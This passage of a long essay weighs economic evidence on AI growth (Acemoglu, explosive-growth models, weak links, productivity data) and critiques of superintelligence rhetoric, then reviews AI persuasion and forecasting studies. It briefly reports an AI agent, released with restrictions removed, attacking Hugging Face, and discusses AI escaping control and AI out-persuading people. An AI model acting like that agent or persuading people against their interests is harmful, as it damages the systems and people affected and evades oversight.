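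*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the more basic objection that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's economic effects but leaves out the most important ones. His formula counts savings on work that people already do. If AI helped a chemist invent a much better battery, the formula would count the hours the chemist saved but not the value of the battery. This is a good reason to treat 0.66% as a forecast of what AI will save on today's tasks, not of its whole effect on the economy.

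### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains how a new technology can also change the economy before it shows up in the statistics. Companies are investing when they retrain staff and reorganise their work, as they did for electricity, but official statistics miss most of this investment because it produces nothing as visible as a building or a machine.

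Suppose a company's 100 workers make 100 chairs a year. One year, ten of them stop making chairs to redesign the workshop, and the company makes only 90. Its measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten workers have produced something valuable. The next year, all 100 workers use the new design and make 115 chairs. Measured productivity rises by 28%, but the company is only 15% more productive than it was at the start. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look roughly like the letter J.

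Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed, once they included the unmeasured investment that accompanied computer hardware and software. If AI needs similar investment, today's statistics could understate its benefits.

But a failed project looks the same at first. If the new workshop had turned out no better than the old one, the company would still have made 90 chairs in the first year. Low productivity after a company adopts AI therefore doesn't show whether a large gain is coming. A better test would be whether companies that reorganised early have become more productive than similar companies that didn't.

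### How growth could explode

Some growth models predict effects hundreds of times larger than Acemoglu's. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed these models in *Explosive growth from AI automation* while at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. They call growth explosive when world output in a year is at least 30% above its previous peak. At that rate, the economy would double in less than three years.

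The argument is that a country today can build more machines but can't manufacture more workers, and each extra machine adds less output when there aren't enough people to run them all. If AI could do everything that workers do, a country could build both, and doubling the number of machines and artificial workers would roughly double output.

Research would add to this. Ideas get harder to find, but one estimate for the US economy implies that doubling research eventually raises productivity by about 25%. If a country doubled its machines, artificial workers and research together, its output would therefore rise by a factor of about 2.5 (2 × 1.25). It could invest the extra output in more machines, workers and research, so each doubling would take less time than the last.

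Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = AK^β. A is productivity, K is capital, which now includes AI workers, and β measures how strongly output responds to capital. Another number, λ/φ, measures how strongly productivity responds to research. Growth accelerates if

λ/φ + β > 1

The 25% estimate corresponds to a λ/φ of 0.32, so β only has to exceed 0.68. Growth would still accelerate even if doubling capital raised output by considerably less than double. The weak point is the assumption that AI can replace workers in general, because the formula doesn't apply otherwise. Erdil and Besiroglu also acknowledge that some economists see institutions as a more fundamental cause of growth than the size of the workforce.

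They then show that growth could exceed 30% a year even if technology stood still, as long as artificial workers were cheap enough. They assume that matching a human brain takes a computer that performs about 10^15 operations per second, and that such a computer cost roughly $15,000 at 2023 prices. An economy that saved a fifth of its income could then build artificial workers fast enough to exceed 30% growth.

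If the brain is ten times as powerful as Erdil and Besiroglu assumed, explosive growth looks unlikely at the computing prices they used. But they expected those prices to halve about every two and a half years, which would offset the error in a little over eight years. A more serious problem is that their calculation leaves out robots. A program can't lay bricks, and an industrial welding robot cost about $100,000. Chips were also scarce. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million human-equivalent AIs, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force.

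They also thought governments were unlikely to stop such growth, because countries would gain so much from AI. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and companies from exporting machinery, but smugglers got the workers, machines and blueprints out. A data centre is much harder to smuggle than a blueprint, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that its size makes AI easier to regulate, at least until AI needs less computing power. Overall, they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against high confidence in that estimate.

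### Why partial automation limits the gains

If you cover the first half of a journey ten times as fast as before, but the second half no faster, your average speed for the whole journey rises by a factor of only 1.8. Even if you could cover the first half instantly, your average speed would only double, because the second half would take as long as before.

Economists describe the same limit using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. A restaurant with few cooks can manage with plenty of waiters if the elasticity is high, but extra waiters are nearly useless if it is low. When the elasticity is 0.5, the formula for output is the same as the formula for average speed, so output would double if AI did half of all tasks in unlimited quantities and the people doing the other half stayed in their current jobs.

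But people whose work AI had taken over could move to the remaining tasks. Each of these would then have twice as many workers, and output would double again, to four times its original level. The table gives the multiple of today's output under both assumptions.

| Tasks that still need people | Workers stay in their jobs | Workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 |
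| 1% | 100 | 10,000 |

The right-hand column comes from the formula that Erdil and Besiroglu use. It assumes that a former accountant is as good at nursing as a nurse, so it describes the long run better than the first few years. Both columns also assume unlimited productivity on the automated tasks. If AI made those tasks only ten times as productive, automating half of them would raise output by a factor of 1.8, or 2.3 if workers moved.

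The results are very sensitive to the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between labour and capital, which they use as a guide to substitution between tasks. If AI automated half of all tasks and workers moved to the other half, output would rise by a factor of 3.5 at the lower end of this range and about 200 at the upper end. The second figure deserves little confidence, but the gap shows that two economists could agree about what AI can do and still make very different forecasts because they assume different elasticities.

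A tenfold increase in output requires growth of about 26% a year over ten years, but less than 5% a year over fifty. The gain has a limit as long as people still have to do some of the tasks, but when only a tiny share is left, the limit is so high that it hardly matters.

### Jones and the weak links

Stanford economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that slow everything else down "weak links". Software makes up roughly 2% of the US economy. A model of this kind would predict that if software became free and unlimited and nothing else changed, Americans would become only about 2% richer. Computers can already do some kinds of mathematics almost instantly, but Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people still have to decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test.

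Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's view that AI will probably be "the most transformative technology of the modern era", and that its abilities will continue to grow very rapidly. But he expects modest economic growth in the medium term, because large gains require people to automate the vast majority of the weak links. He also warns that weak links could make AI's risks arrive sooner than its benefits, since an attacker needs to break only one link to do great damage.

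Jones and Christopher Tonetti examined how much past growth came from automation. They assume that a company replaces workers with machines when the two cost the same, so the company gains nothing at first. It gains later, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. If American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their growth in total factor productivity between then and 2023, even with better machines for the tasks already automated.

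This supports the view that AI is the latest stage of a very long process. However, the evidence has an unusual weakness, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to work out which tasks businesses automated each year. They call this a "heroic measurement".

They then used the model to simulate the future. If automation continues as it has in business generally, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been much faster, income becomes infinite around 2060, which means that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe. This happens only when AI takes over the last weak links.

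Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary. Coey (2026) discussed the paper in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* less than three weeks before the March 29 version, and quoted a forecast that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable after 2100. The argument about weak links is much more reliable than any of these dates.

Coey thinks weak links explain most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists. The two sides can accept the same formula and still disagree about which tasks will remain weak links. An economist may assume a hospital will always need people to examine patients and take responsibility for mistakes. Someone who expects superintelligence will reply that robots and better AI will eventually do this too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a 2026 model in which growth can become explosive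 despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

### More code, but not as much more software

Programming is a good place to look for weak links because programmers use AI heavily and leave detailed records of their work. In a July 2026 study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found that they submitted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program, at 2.09 times the baseline rate. This is a very large effect on a real part of the job, but a pull request can be anything from a major new feature to a corrected spelling mistake, so doubling the number of pull requests doesn't necessarily double the amount of useful software.

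In results that MIT Sloan published in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't increase correspondingly.

Weak links could explain the difference between the first two figures. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed to release a program, and that testing, design and decisions take the rest. If AI made the coding 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, developers could release programs 30% more often. These shares are invented. Another possible explanation is that developers are using AI to write code that nobody needs. If weak links are the explanation, releases should start to catch up once AI gets better at testing and design. Downloads may not, because people have only so much time to try new apps.

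### Companies and profits

Businesses outside the software industry are adopting AI steadily, but many have not yet seen a financial benefit. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on responses to the same US Census Bureau question, according to an August 2026 article by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. This figure doesn't measure how much work AI does, because a firm that uses AI to write one advertisement counts the same as one that has reorganised around it.

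McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were rolling out agents widely, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. This fits the normal-technology view well, because adoption grew quickly and reported benefits didn't. The survey is weaker evidence about productivity. If all the law firms in a city use AI to work faster and then compete by cutting their fees, their clients gain, but the firms' profits may not change. The survey answers also depend on how well managers can tell what caused a change in profit.

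### Young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, used payroll records to examine AI's effect on jobs. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

This is worrying evidence, partly because firms can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss experienced staff. An employer who lets AI draft simple contracts may keep every senior lawyer and hire fewer graduates. But AI isn't the only possible cause. Technology companies hired unusually many people during the pandemic, and higher interest rates later made them more cautious. The 19% gap is also between groups of workers, so it doesn't mean that AI has destroyed 19% of these jobs.

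The wider job market shows no sign of mass unemployment. The US unemployment rate fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% a year later, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). The lower rate is weak evidence of a strong job market, because the workforce shrank as people retired and the government restricted immigration. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, and the article describes young Americans as virtually locked out of the labour market. It also reports that uncertainty, some of it about AI, has made companies slower to fill vacancies. Uncertainty about AI might therefore be reducing hiring even if AI is not yet doing much of the work.

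### The official productivity figures

American labour productivity, or output per hour, has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports an increase of 2.1% over the whole year, which is more useful because quarterly figures vary a lot.

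The faster growth could be an early benefit of AI, but it began about three years before the release of ChatGPT, which is too early for AI to be the main cause. According to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), productivity grew by 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. Growth therefore slowed while AI became more capable and more companies adopted it. The figures also don't clearly show the dip at the start of a J-curve, although other changes in the economy could be hiding it.

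These statistics measure output per hour, not total factor productivity, and output per hour can rise just because companies buy more equipment. *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that business spending on equipment grew at an annual rate of 21.8% in the third quarter. It also reports that economic growth for the quarter was revised from 3.4% to 4.3% because consumers spent more than the government had first estimated and businesses invested more, mostly in AI. A new data centre counts towards economic output when a company builds it, even if nobody finds a profitable use for it. Strong growth during an AI building boom is therefore poor evidence that AI has made other businesses more productive.

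The revision will probably also raise the productivity figure, which came out three weeks earlier. If the extra output required no extra hours, productivity growth over the year would be about 2.3% instead of 2.1%.

Revisions to official productivity data make Acemoglu's forecast almost impossible to test. He expected AI to add less than 0.07% a year to productivity. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised second-quarter productivity growth from an annual rate of 1.4% to 2.1%, it raised its estimate of the level of productivity by about 0.17%, more than two years of the gain he predicted. An effect as large as the one Aghion and Bunel estimated would be easier to detect, but detecting it would still take several years of data and a way to rule out other causes.

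The share of output that goes to workers fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Automation would lower this share, since owners of machines would receive more of the income. But many other things affect it too, so we can't tell from this figure alone how much of the fall came from AI.

### AI companies' revenue

AI companies' sales have grown much faster than any of these measures. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that it was close to $70 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source quoted by Reuters. These figures are unaudited. Companies usually calculate annualised revenue by multiplying a recent month's sales by twelve, so it can be much higher than their revenue over the past year.

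If the latest two figures are right, customers are paying the two companies about $135 billion a year. The 0.66% gain Acemoglu expected by the mid-2030s would be worth roughly $200 billion a year in an economy of just over $30 trillion. AI would already have delivered that gain if all the customers were American businesses and each dollar they spent on AI brought them a net benefit of about $1.50.

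Neither assumption is safe. Many customers live in other countries, some use AI for fun, and companies often spend money on experiments that fail. But companies can't keep increasing their spending this quickly for many years unless AI is useful to them. The revenue figures are therefore better evidence against Acemoglu's low forecast than the productivity figures are, but they are weak evidence for explosive growth.

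### What these figures can decide

The measurements show that developers clearly produce more code with AI and that customers pay a lot for it, so it is hard to argue that AI is useless. Like the growth and unemployment figures that Thompson cited in May, they also suggest that AI hasn't yet transformed the economy. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will diffuse slowly, and a rapid transformation would have counted against it.

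However, models that predict explosive growth can make much the same prediction for the early years. Suppose AI takes over one additional percentage point of the economy's tasks every year and does them in unlimited quantities, while everyone else stays in their current job. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output would grow by about 1% in the first year and by only 2% a year when AI was doing half of all tasks. Growth would reach 11% once people did only a tenth of the tasks, and output would double in the year their share fell from 2% to 1%. Automation would proceed at the same pace throughout, but the first fifty years of growth figures would show almost no sign of the later acceleration.

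Real economies won't develop as neatly as the example, but it shows why modest growth in 2026 is weak evidence about growth in 2040. Tracking which tasks still need people, and whether that list is getting shorter, would be more useful. If agents took over the testing and design of software and releases still rose by only 30%, the case for explosive growth would be much weaker. Slow diffusion would be much harder to defend if releases began to rise as fast as coding activity and the same happened in fields such as medicine and construction.

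## The case that talk of a superior being is rhetoric

Economic figures can't yet settle the matter, so people who predict superintelligence have to rely on other arguments. Some critics say these people use terms like "superintelligence" and "new species" instead of giving reasons. Others say that companies profit from using these terms, or that the terms give a false picture of what human beings are. These criticisms need separate answers, because a company can profit from a claim that is well argued and true.

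### A "rhetorical crutch"

In September 2026, several Anthropic employees wrote online that the kinds of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. The next day, the computer scientist Cal Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough.

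AI companies reply that their models will solve the problem by programming better versions of themselves. Newport calls this "a rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science fiction in a serious tone without addressing the technical details.

This is a fair complaint about some people who appeal to self-improvement. Suppose a critic objects that language models learn little from experience after training. The reply "A smarter model will fix that" would answer any other objection just as well, so it gives no reason to think that anyone can fix this problem. But self-improvement is an empirical claim if the speaker specifies how much AI research AI already does and what would show that the research was speeding up. Newport's post also has little technical detail. He writes that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away" but doesn't name any of them.

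### How a forecast becomes a certainty

Predictions of runaway progress are older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge said he was more certain that machines would transform humanity than he was about how they would do it.

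The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the most ambitious attempt to justify this confidence. He accepts that every technology eventually levels off, but argues that each one prepares the way for a faster successor, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. He traces the pattern back to the Big Bang and expects humans and AI to merge in the mid-2040s. But a curve that will soon level off can look just like one that won't. Sceptics who extrapolate from curves have the same problem. In 2005 Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent critic, estimated that internet use would level off at about 72% of people, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

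Fisher and Severini class Bostrom with the writers who think superintelligence is likely, not inevitable. They note that he rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts. They object that many of those experts had probably absorbed the same arguments, so the surveys made old assumptions look like scientific findings. In one survey, only 31% of the people invited replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. These figures are a good reason to give the survey little weight, but Bostrom didn't replace argument with rhetoric, because he gave evidence that other people could check.

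The charge better fits Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later became head of Microsoft AI. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), he treats continued exponential growth as beyond doubt. Fisher and Severini find that he sometimes explains this growth by demand, costs and the incentives of inventors, and at other times treats it as a property of technology itself. The second explanation implies that nobody is responsible for the result, while the first leaves people a choice, because a government can change incentives, for instance by taxing chips.

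Companies that believe someone will build AGI whatever they do have a strong reason to build it first. Fisher and Severini warn that this belief could help bring AGI about. But many people who expect disaster don't think it is inevitable. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance faster; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms. It concludes that all three camps present AI's path as fixed, but its own summaries of the texts suggest otherwise. MIRI wants governments to halt or strictly regulate the work, which would be pointless if nothing could stop it, and DAIR says that communities can refuse harmful systems.

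Fisher and Severini also point out that sceptics rely on assumptions about history that nobody can prove. One is that AI will spread slowly because electricity did.

### Money and guardianship

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argued in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* in December 2025 that predictions of superintelligence are a strategy for gaining power. He thinks the strategy works partly by attracting capital, because investors who believe that a company is building humanity's last invention may not ask when it will make a profit. It also lets executives present themselves as guardians. People who believe that AGI is coming and could be catastrophic may conclude that a responsible company should build it before a reckless one does, which makes going faster look like the safe choice.

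The journalist Brian Merchant, quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, wrote that frightening customers is no problem for OpenAI when "what you're selling is the fearsome power that your service promises". In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise utopia and people who warn of extinction both exaggerate what AI can do.

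O'Sullivan's main example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft, which has invested $13 billion in the company, offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that "It was never about saving humanity; it was about profit." The episode shows that the board had less power than its legal position suggested. But it is a poor test of whether OpenAI's staff believed their own warnings, because the board had complained about Altman's honesty, and employees could disagree about whether removing him would make anyone safer.

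O'Sullivan also says that the guardian's role conveniently requires minimal regulation, but his own examples suggest otherwise. He complains that governments have concentrated on the most advanced models. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, required companies to share technical information about such models with the government. That burdened the same companies that O'Sullivan accuses of using superintelligence to avoid oversight. Andreessen has the opposite theory, that executives spread alarm because they want regulation that would keep smaller competitors out. Either could be right about a particular executive. But if critics can explain both support for regulation and opposition to it as self-interest, we learn little from that explanation about why people say what they say.

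Newport doubts that money is the main motive. Conversations with sources connected to the leading companies have increasingly convinced him that many people there really believe in superintelligence. He blames this belief for the attack on Hugging Face, although he accepts that OpenAI's interest in selling shares to the public may have added to the pressure. In his view, OpenAI was desperate to do well on a hacking test, so it took a fairly common kind of agent, removed restrictions, added dangerous features and released many copies without adequate barriers. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway and hoping that one will go long enough without crashing to win a navigation contest. If he is right, their sincere belief is part of the danger, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race may care less about the damage they do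 on the way.

Neither greed nor sincerity determines whether a claim is true. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. A motive matters most when we have to take the speaker's word. If a company announces that an unreleased model is frighteningly capable and lets nobody else test it, its interest in impressing investors is a good reason to doubt the claim. Once independent researchers have tested the model, the company's motives hardly matter.

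### Whether warnings crowd out present harms

O'Sullivan's most serious accusation is that talk of superintelligence makes people neglect those AI already harms. He describes warehouse workers whose movements are dictated by a handheld device, and content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who look at images of abuse all day so that software can learn to recognise them. These harms deserve attention whether or not superintelligence is possible. It is a separate question whether warnings about superintelligence cause people to pay less attention to them.

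*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes one version of the accusation, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation of the investment, and it could also explain the rise in worry about extinction. Even if the warnings did bring in money, it wouldn't follow that people cared less about present harms, such as those to warehouse workers.

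Researchers have tested part of this argument. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about current harms. This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers who worry more about one risk must worry less about another.

Institutions are different, because a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend the same morning on workplace surveillance. O'Sullivan also thinks young researchers choose superintelligence over present harms because it offers money and prestige, which is plausible. His evidence about governments is weaker, since he concedes that the European Union's AI Act regulates present harms and only "devotes a section" to the risks of future models. A better test would compare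 how much money and time governments and foundations gave to present harms before and after warnings about extinction became common in 2023.

### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026. CBS News reported that in the posts announcing his decision, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by pursuing superintelligence. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he probably gave up a lot of money. His resignation makes it very unlikely that he was trying to raise the value of Anthropic's shares, but it doesn't show that he is right about the danger, since people have made great sacrifices for false beliefs.

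More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, since most signers keep their jobs and shares. If Merchant is right that fear sells AI, a public warning might even make those shares more valuable. The letter is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's resignation, although it would be odd if more than a thousand people had all signed it as marketing.

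Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. People could read his estimate as an advertisement for Anthropic or as a brave admission about his employer, but neither reading helps us decide whether 10% is too high.

The same is true of temperament. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 because of his fears about AI, has said that experts' optimism or pessimism about AI comes down to disposition, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed". This may explain why he takes the risk more seriously than some of his colleagues do, but he could still be right about it.

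### The interests behind "only a tool"

People who call AI an ordinary tool can have just as much at stake. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, which would face lower costs and fewer delays if governments didn't regulate them. In his manifesto, he presents technology as the answer to every material problem. Oldenburg and Papyshev note that he often dismisses people who worry about inequality or safety as "Luddites" or "communists". Using such name-calling to support his case is rhetoric in the bad sense.

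In *The death of humanity*, a commentary for Fortune, AI company co-founder Stephen Messer (2026) argues that most people who call AI dangerous "need it to be dangerous, because being dangerous makes them important". He says experts spent a decade predicting mass unemployment, and that when it didn't happen, "the same people" switched in late 2023 to predicting superintelligence and extinction.

This history is wrong, because Bostrom defined superintelligence in 1998 and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in May 2023, before the supposed switch. Messer's unemployment figures are relevant to predictions about jobs, but they can't show whether a machine will escape human control. He also cites March 2026 research in which Anthropic's economists found no detectable rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. He treats this as an admission by a company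 that sells a frightening future, but a company that needed people to be frightened would have had a good reason not to publish it.

Whether Messer's employment figures are right doesn't depend on what his company sells. Yet by his own standard, we should be suspicious of his optimism, because he founded an AI company and gains if customers and lawmakers stop worrying. That suspicion would be as unfair to him as his argument is to others.

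Either way of speaking can also help a company avoid blame. A company that calls AI only a tool can say that a customer misused it, and one that says an agent "went rogue" can present itself as a victim of its own product. Newport calls the Hugging Face attack negligence, which directs attention to the people who designed the experiment. His account of who was responsible does not depend on his view that superintelligence is a fairy tale.

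### What "superhuman" leaves out

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the word "superhuman" even when the person using it is sincere. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she describes asking Yoshua Bengio at a September 2023 conference how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could be superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She agrees with Bengio that unreliable AI in defence and critical infrastructure is dangerous and that governments urgently need to control it, but she thinks he could make that case without using the word.

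She worries that people who call such a system superhuman imply that being human consists of completing tasks. A hospital might buy software to fill in charts and calculate doses, then announce that it has a superhuman nurse. The software may be better than any nurse at both tasks. But nurses also notice when a patient is frightened and sit with people who are dying, and calling the software a superhuman nurse implies that these aren't part of the job. Managers who believed that might cut the time nurses have for this work.

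The usual reply is that "superhuman" describes performance, not worth. A crane lifts more than any weightlifter, and nobody feels diminished by cranes. The reply also holds for chess programs, but it is weaker for intelligence in general, because many people think their intelligence is part of what makes them valuable and would hear "superhuman intelligence" as a judgment on themselves. Vallor therefore has a strong case against calling an AI a superior being, and a good one against using "superhuman" without naming the task.

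Her case against the idea of superintelligence is much weaker. Bostrom's definition includes wisdom and social skills, so speed at solving problems wouldn't be enough to meet it. She also asserts that an AI tool is "dark inside", meaning it has no experiences, which others dispute. Her argument doesn't need this premise, because even if a conscious machine did every job better than people, it wouldn't follow that a person's value lies in doing jobs. A lack of empathy also wouldn't make a very capable system safer.

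### How people make sense of AI

Vallor and O'Sullivan both assume that words like "superhuman" and "superintelligence" change how people think. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied the words people use about AI in 371,312 English-language newspaper articles and 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, most of them published between 2018 and 2023. A program grouped words that appear in similar contexts. One group, which the researchers labelled "Existential Risk", included "take over", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out".

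Anthis also conducted 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals he found through LinkedIn. He held 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and 13 people took part both times.

The researchers identified three main disagreements: whether developers should write rules for AI or let it learn from data, whether an AI system is more like a tool or a coworker, and whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Opinions about what AI is varied widely. One interviewee called a chatbot an "early proto-entity", while another dismissed talk of AI coworkers as "more a marketing ploy". A researcher at a leading AI laboratory said that AI systems, even superintelligent ones, probably have no subjectivity and no overarching goal. People in the field can evidently believe in superintelligence without imagining a new kind of being.

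Several interviewees used the idea of a neutral tool to explain who or what should be blamed. One said that a computer is only as biased as the data people give it, and another said, "There's no such thing as bias in an AI." But one developer said that he and his colleagues couldn't just close their eyes and blame the data. These comments are some evidence that calling AI a tool can help developers disclaim responsibility, although a person can do so and still hold its makers responsible.

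Anthis and his colleagues suggest that warnings can backfire. When someone argues that governments must regulate the industry strictly because superintelligence is coming, investors may remember only that superintelligence is coming. Their example is Yudkowsky, who has campaigned for years to slow AI down. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". If Altman is right, one of the best-known opponents of the AI race unintentionally helped to start it. O'Sullivan's account of deliberate strategy doesn't cover this case.

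The researchers say they didn't measure whether any of these words change people's judgment. A person may call AI a companion because they already think of it as one, so if words and opinions are linked, either could influence the other. The interviewees were also English-speaking professionals who volunteered, and they may think about AI very differently from the general public.

Researchers can test whether descriptions of AI change people's judgments by describing the same system differently to different people. Allison Chen and colleagues did this in a 2025 study that Anthis and his colleagues cite, and found that portraying language models as machines, tools or companions affected which mental capacities people attributed to them. To test O'Sullivan's argument, researchers would have to describe AI as a "new species" to some people and as "productivity software" to others, then ask both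 groups about regulation, investment and who should be in charge.

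## How far AI abilities exceed human ones

Narayanan and Kapoor claimed that there are few real-world tasks at which AI can outperform people by as much as it does at chess. They predicted that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and they were most confident about teams of people with simple automated tools. Recent results provide a way to test this prediction.

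Alexander objected that humans did not evolve to get the best possible score in a forecasting contest, so there is no reason to think they have reached it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied with their argument about tools and training, but later experiments are more informative than either side's reasoning.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far. In three of its four experiments, paid online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI that tried to change their minds, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

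The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and could win a £1,000 prize. The table gives the results in points on the 100-point scale.

| Persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
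| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was more persuasive than every human group. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. In coaching, debaters could argue with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they used more facts but weren't significantly more persuasive.

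AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, which suggests that the AI won by saying more rather than by understanding people better.

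In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. People who talked to them gave about 7p more than the control group, and people who talked to Claude gave about 21p more.

This is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because the donors gave up money. But someone who gives 21p to a children's charity isn't acting against their own interest in the usual sense, since they may care about the children and be glad they gave. The prediction is about something more like talking a pensioner into sending her savings to a stranger. Researchers could test it harmlessly by offering people two boxes of money and paying the persuader each time someone chooses the box with less.

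The experiments also fall short of the prediction because the human persuaders worked alone. They couldn't paste in prepared answers, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text. A team with a good library of arguments might close much of a gap that comes from typing speed.

So the exact prediction still stands, but the reasoning behind it looks weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor thought human limitations matter this much in few real tasks, and persuading strangers by text appears to be one of them. AI was more persuasive than the experts, but this didn't give it lasting control over people's opinions. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect and any effect on donations were no longer detectable.

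### Forecasting

In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that people still predicted events better than AI, and projected that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On September 5, an AI won the platform's seasonal tournament for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

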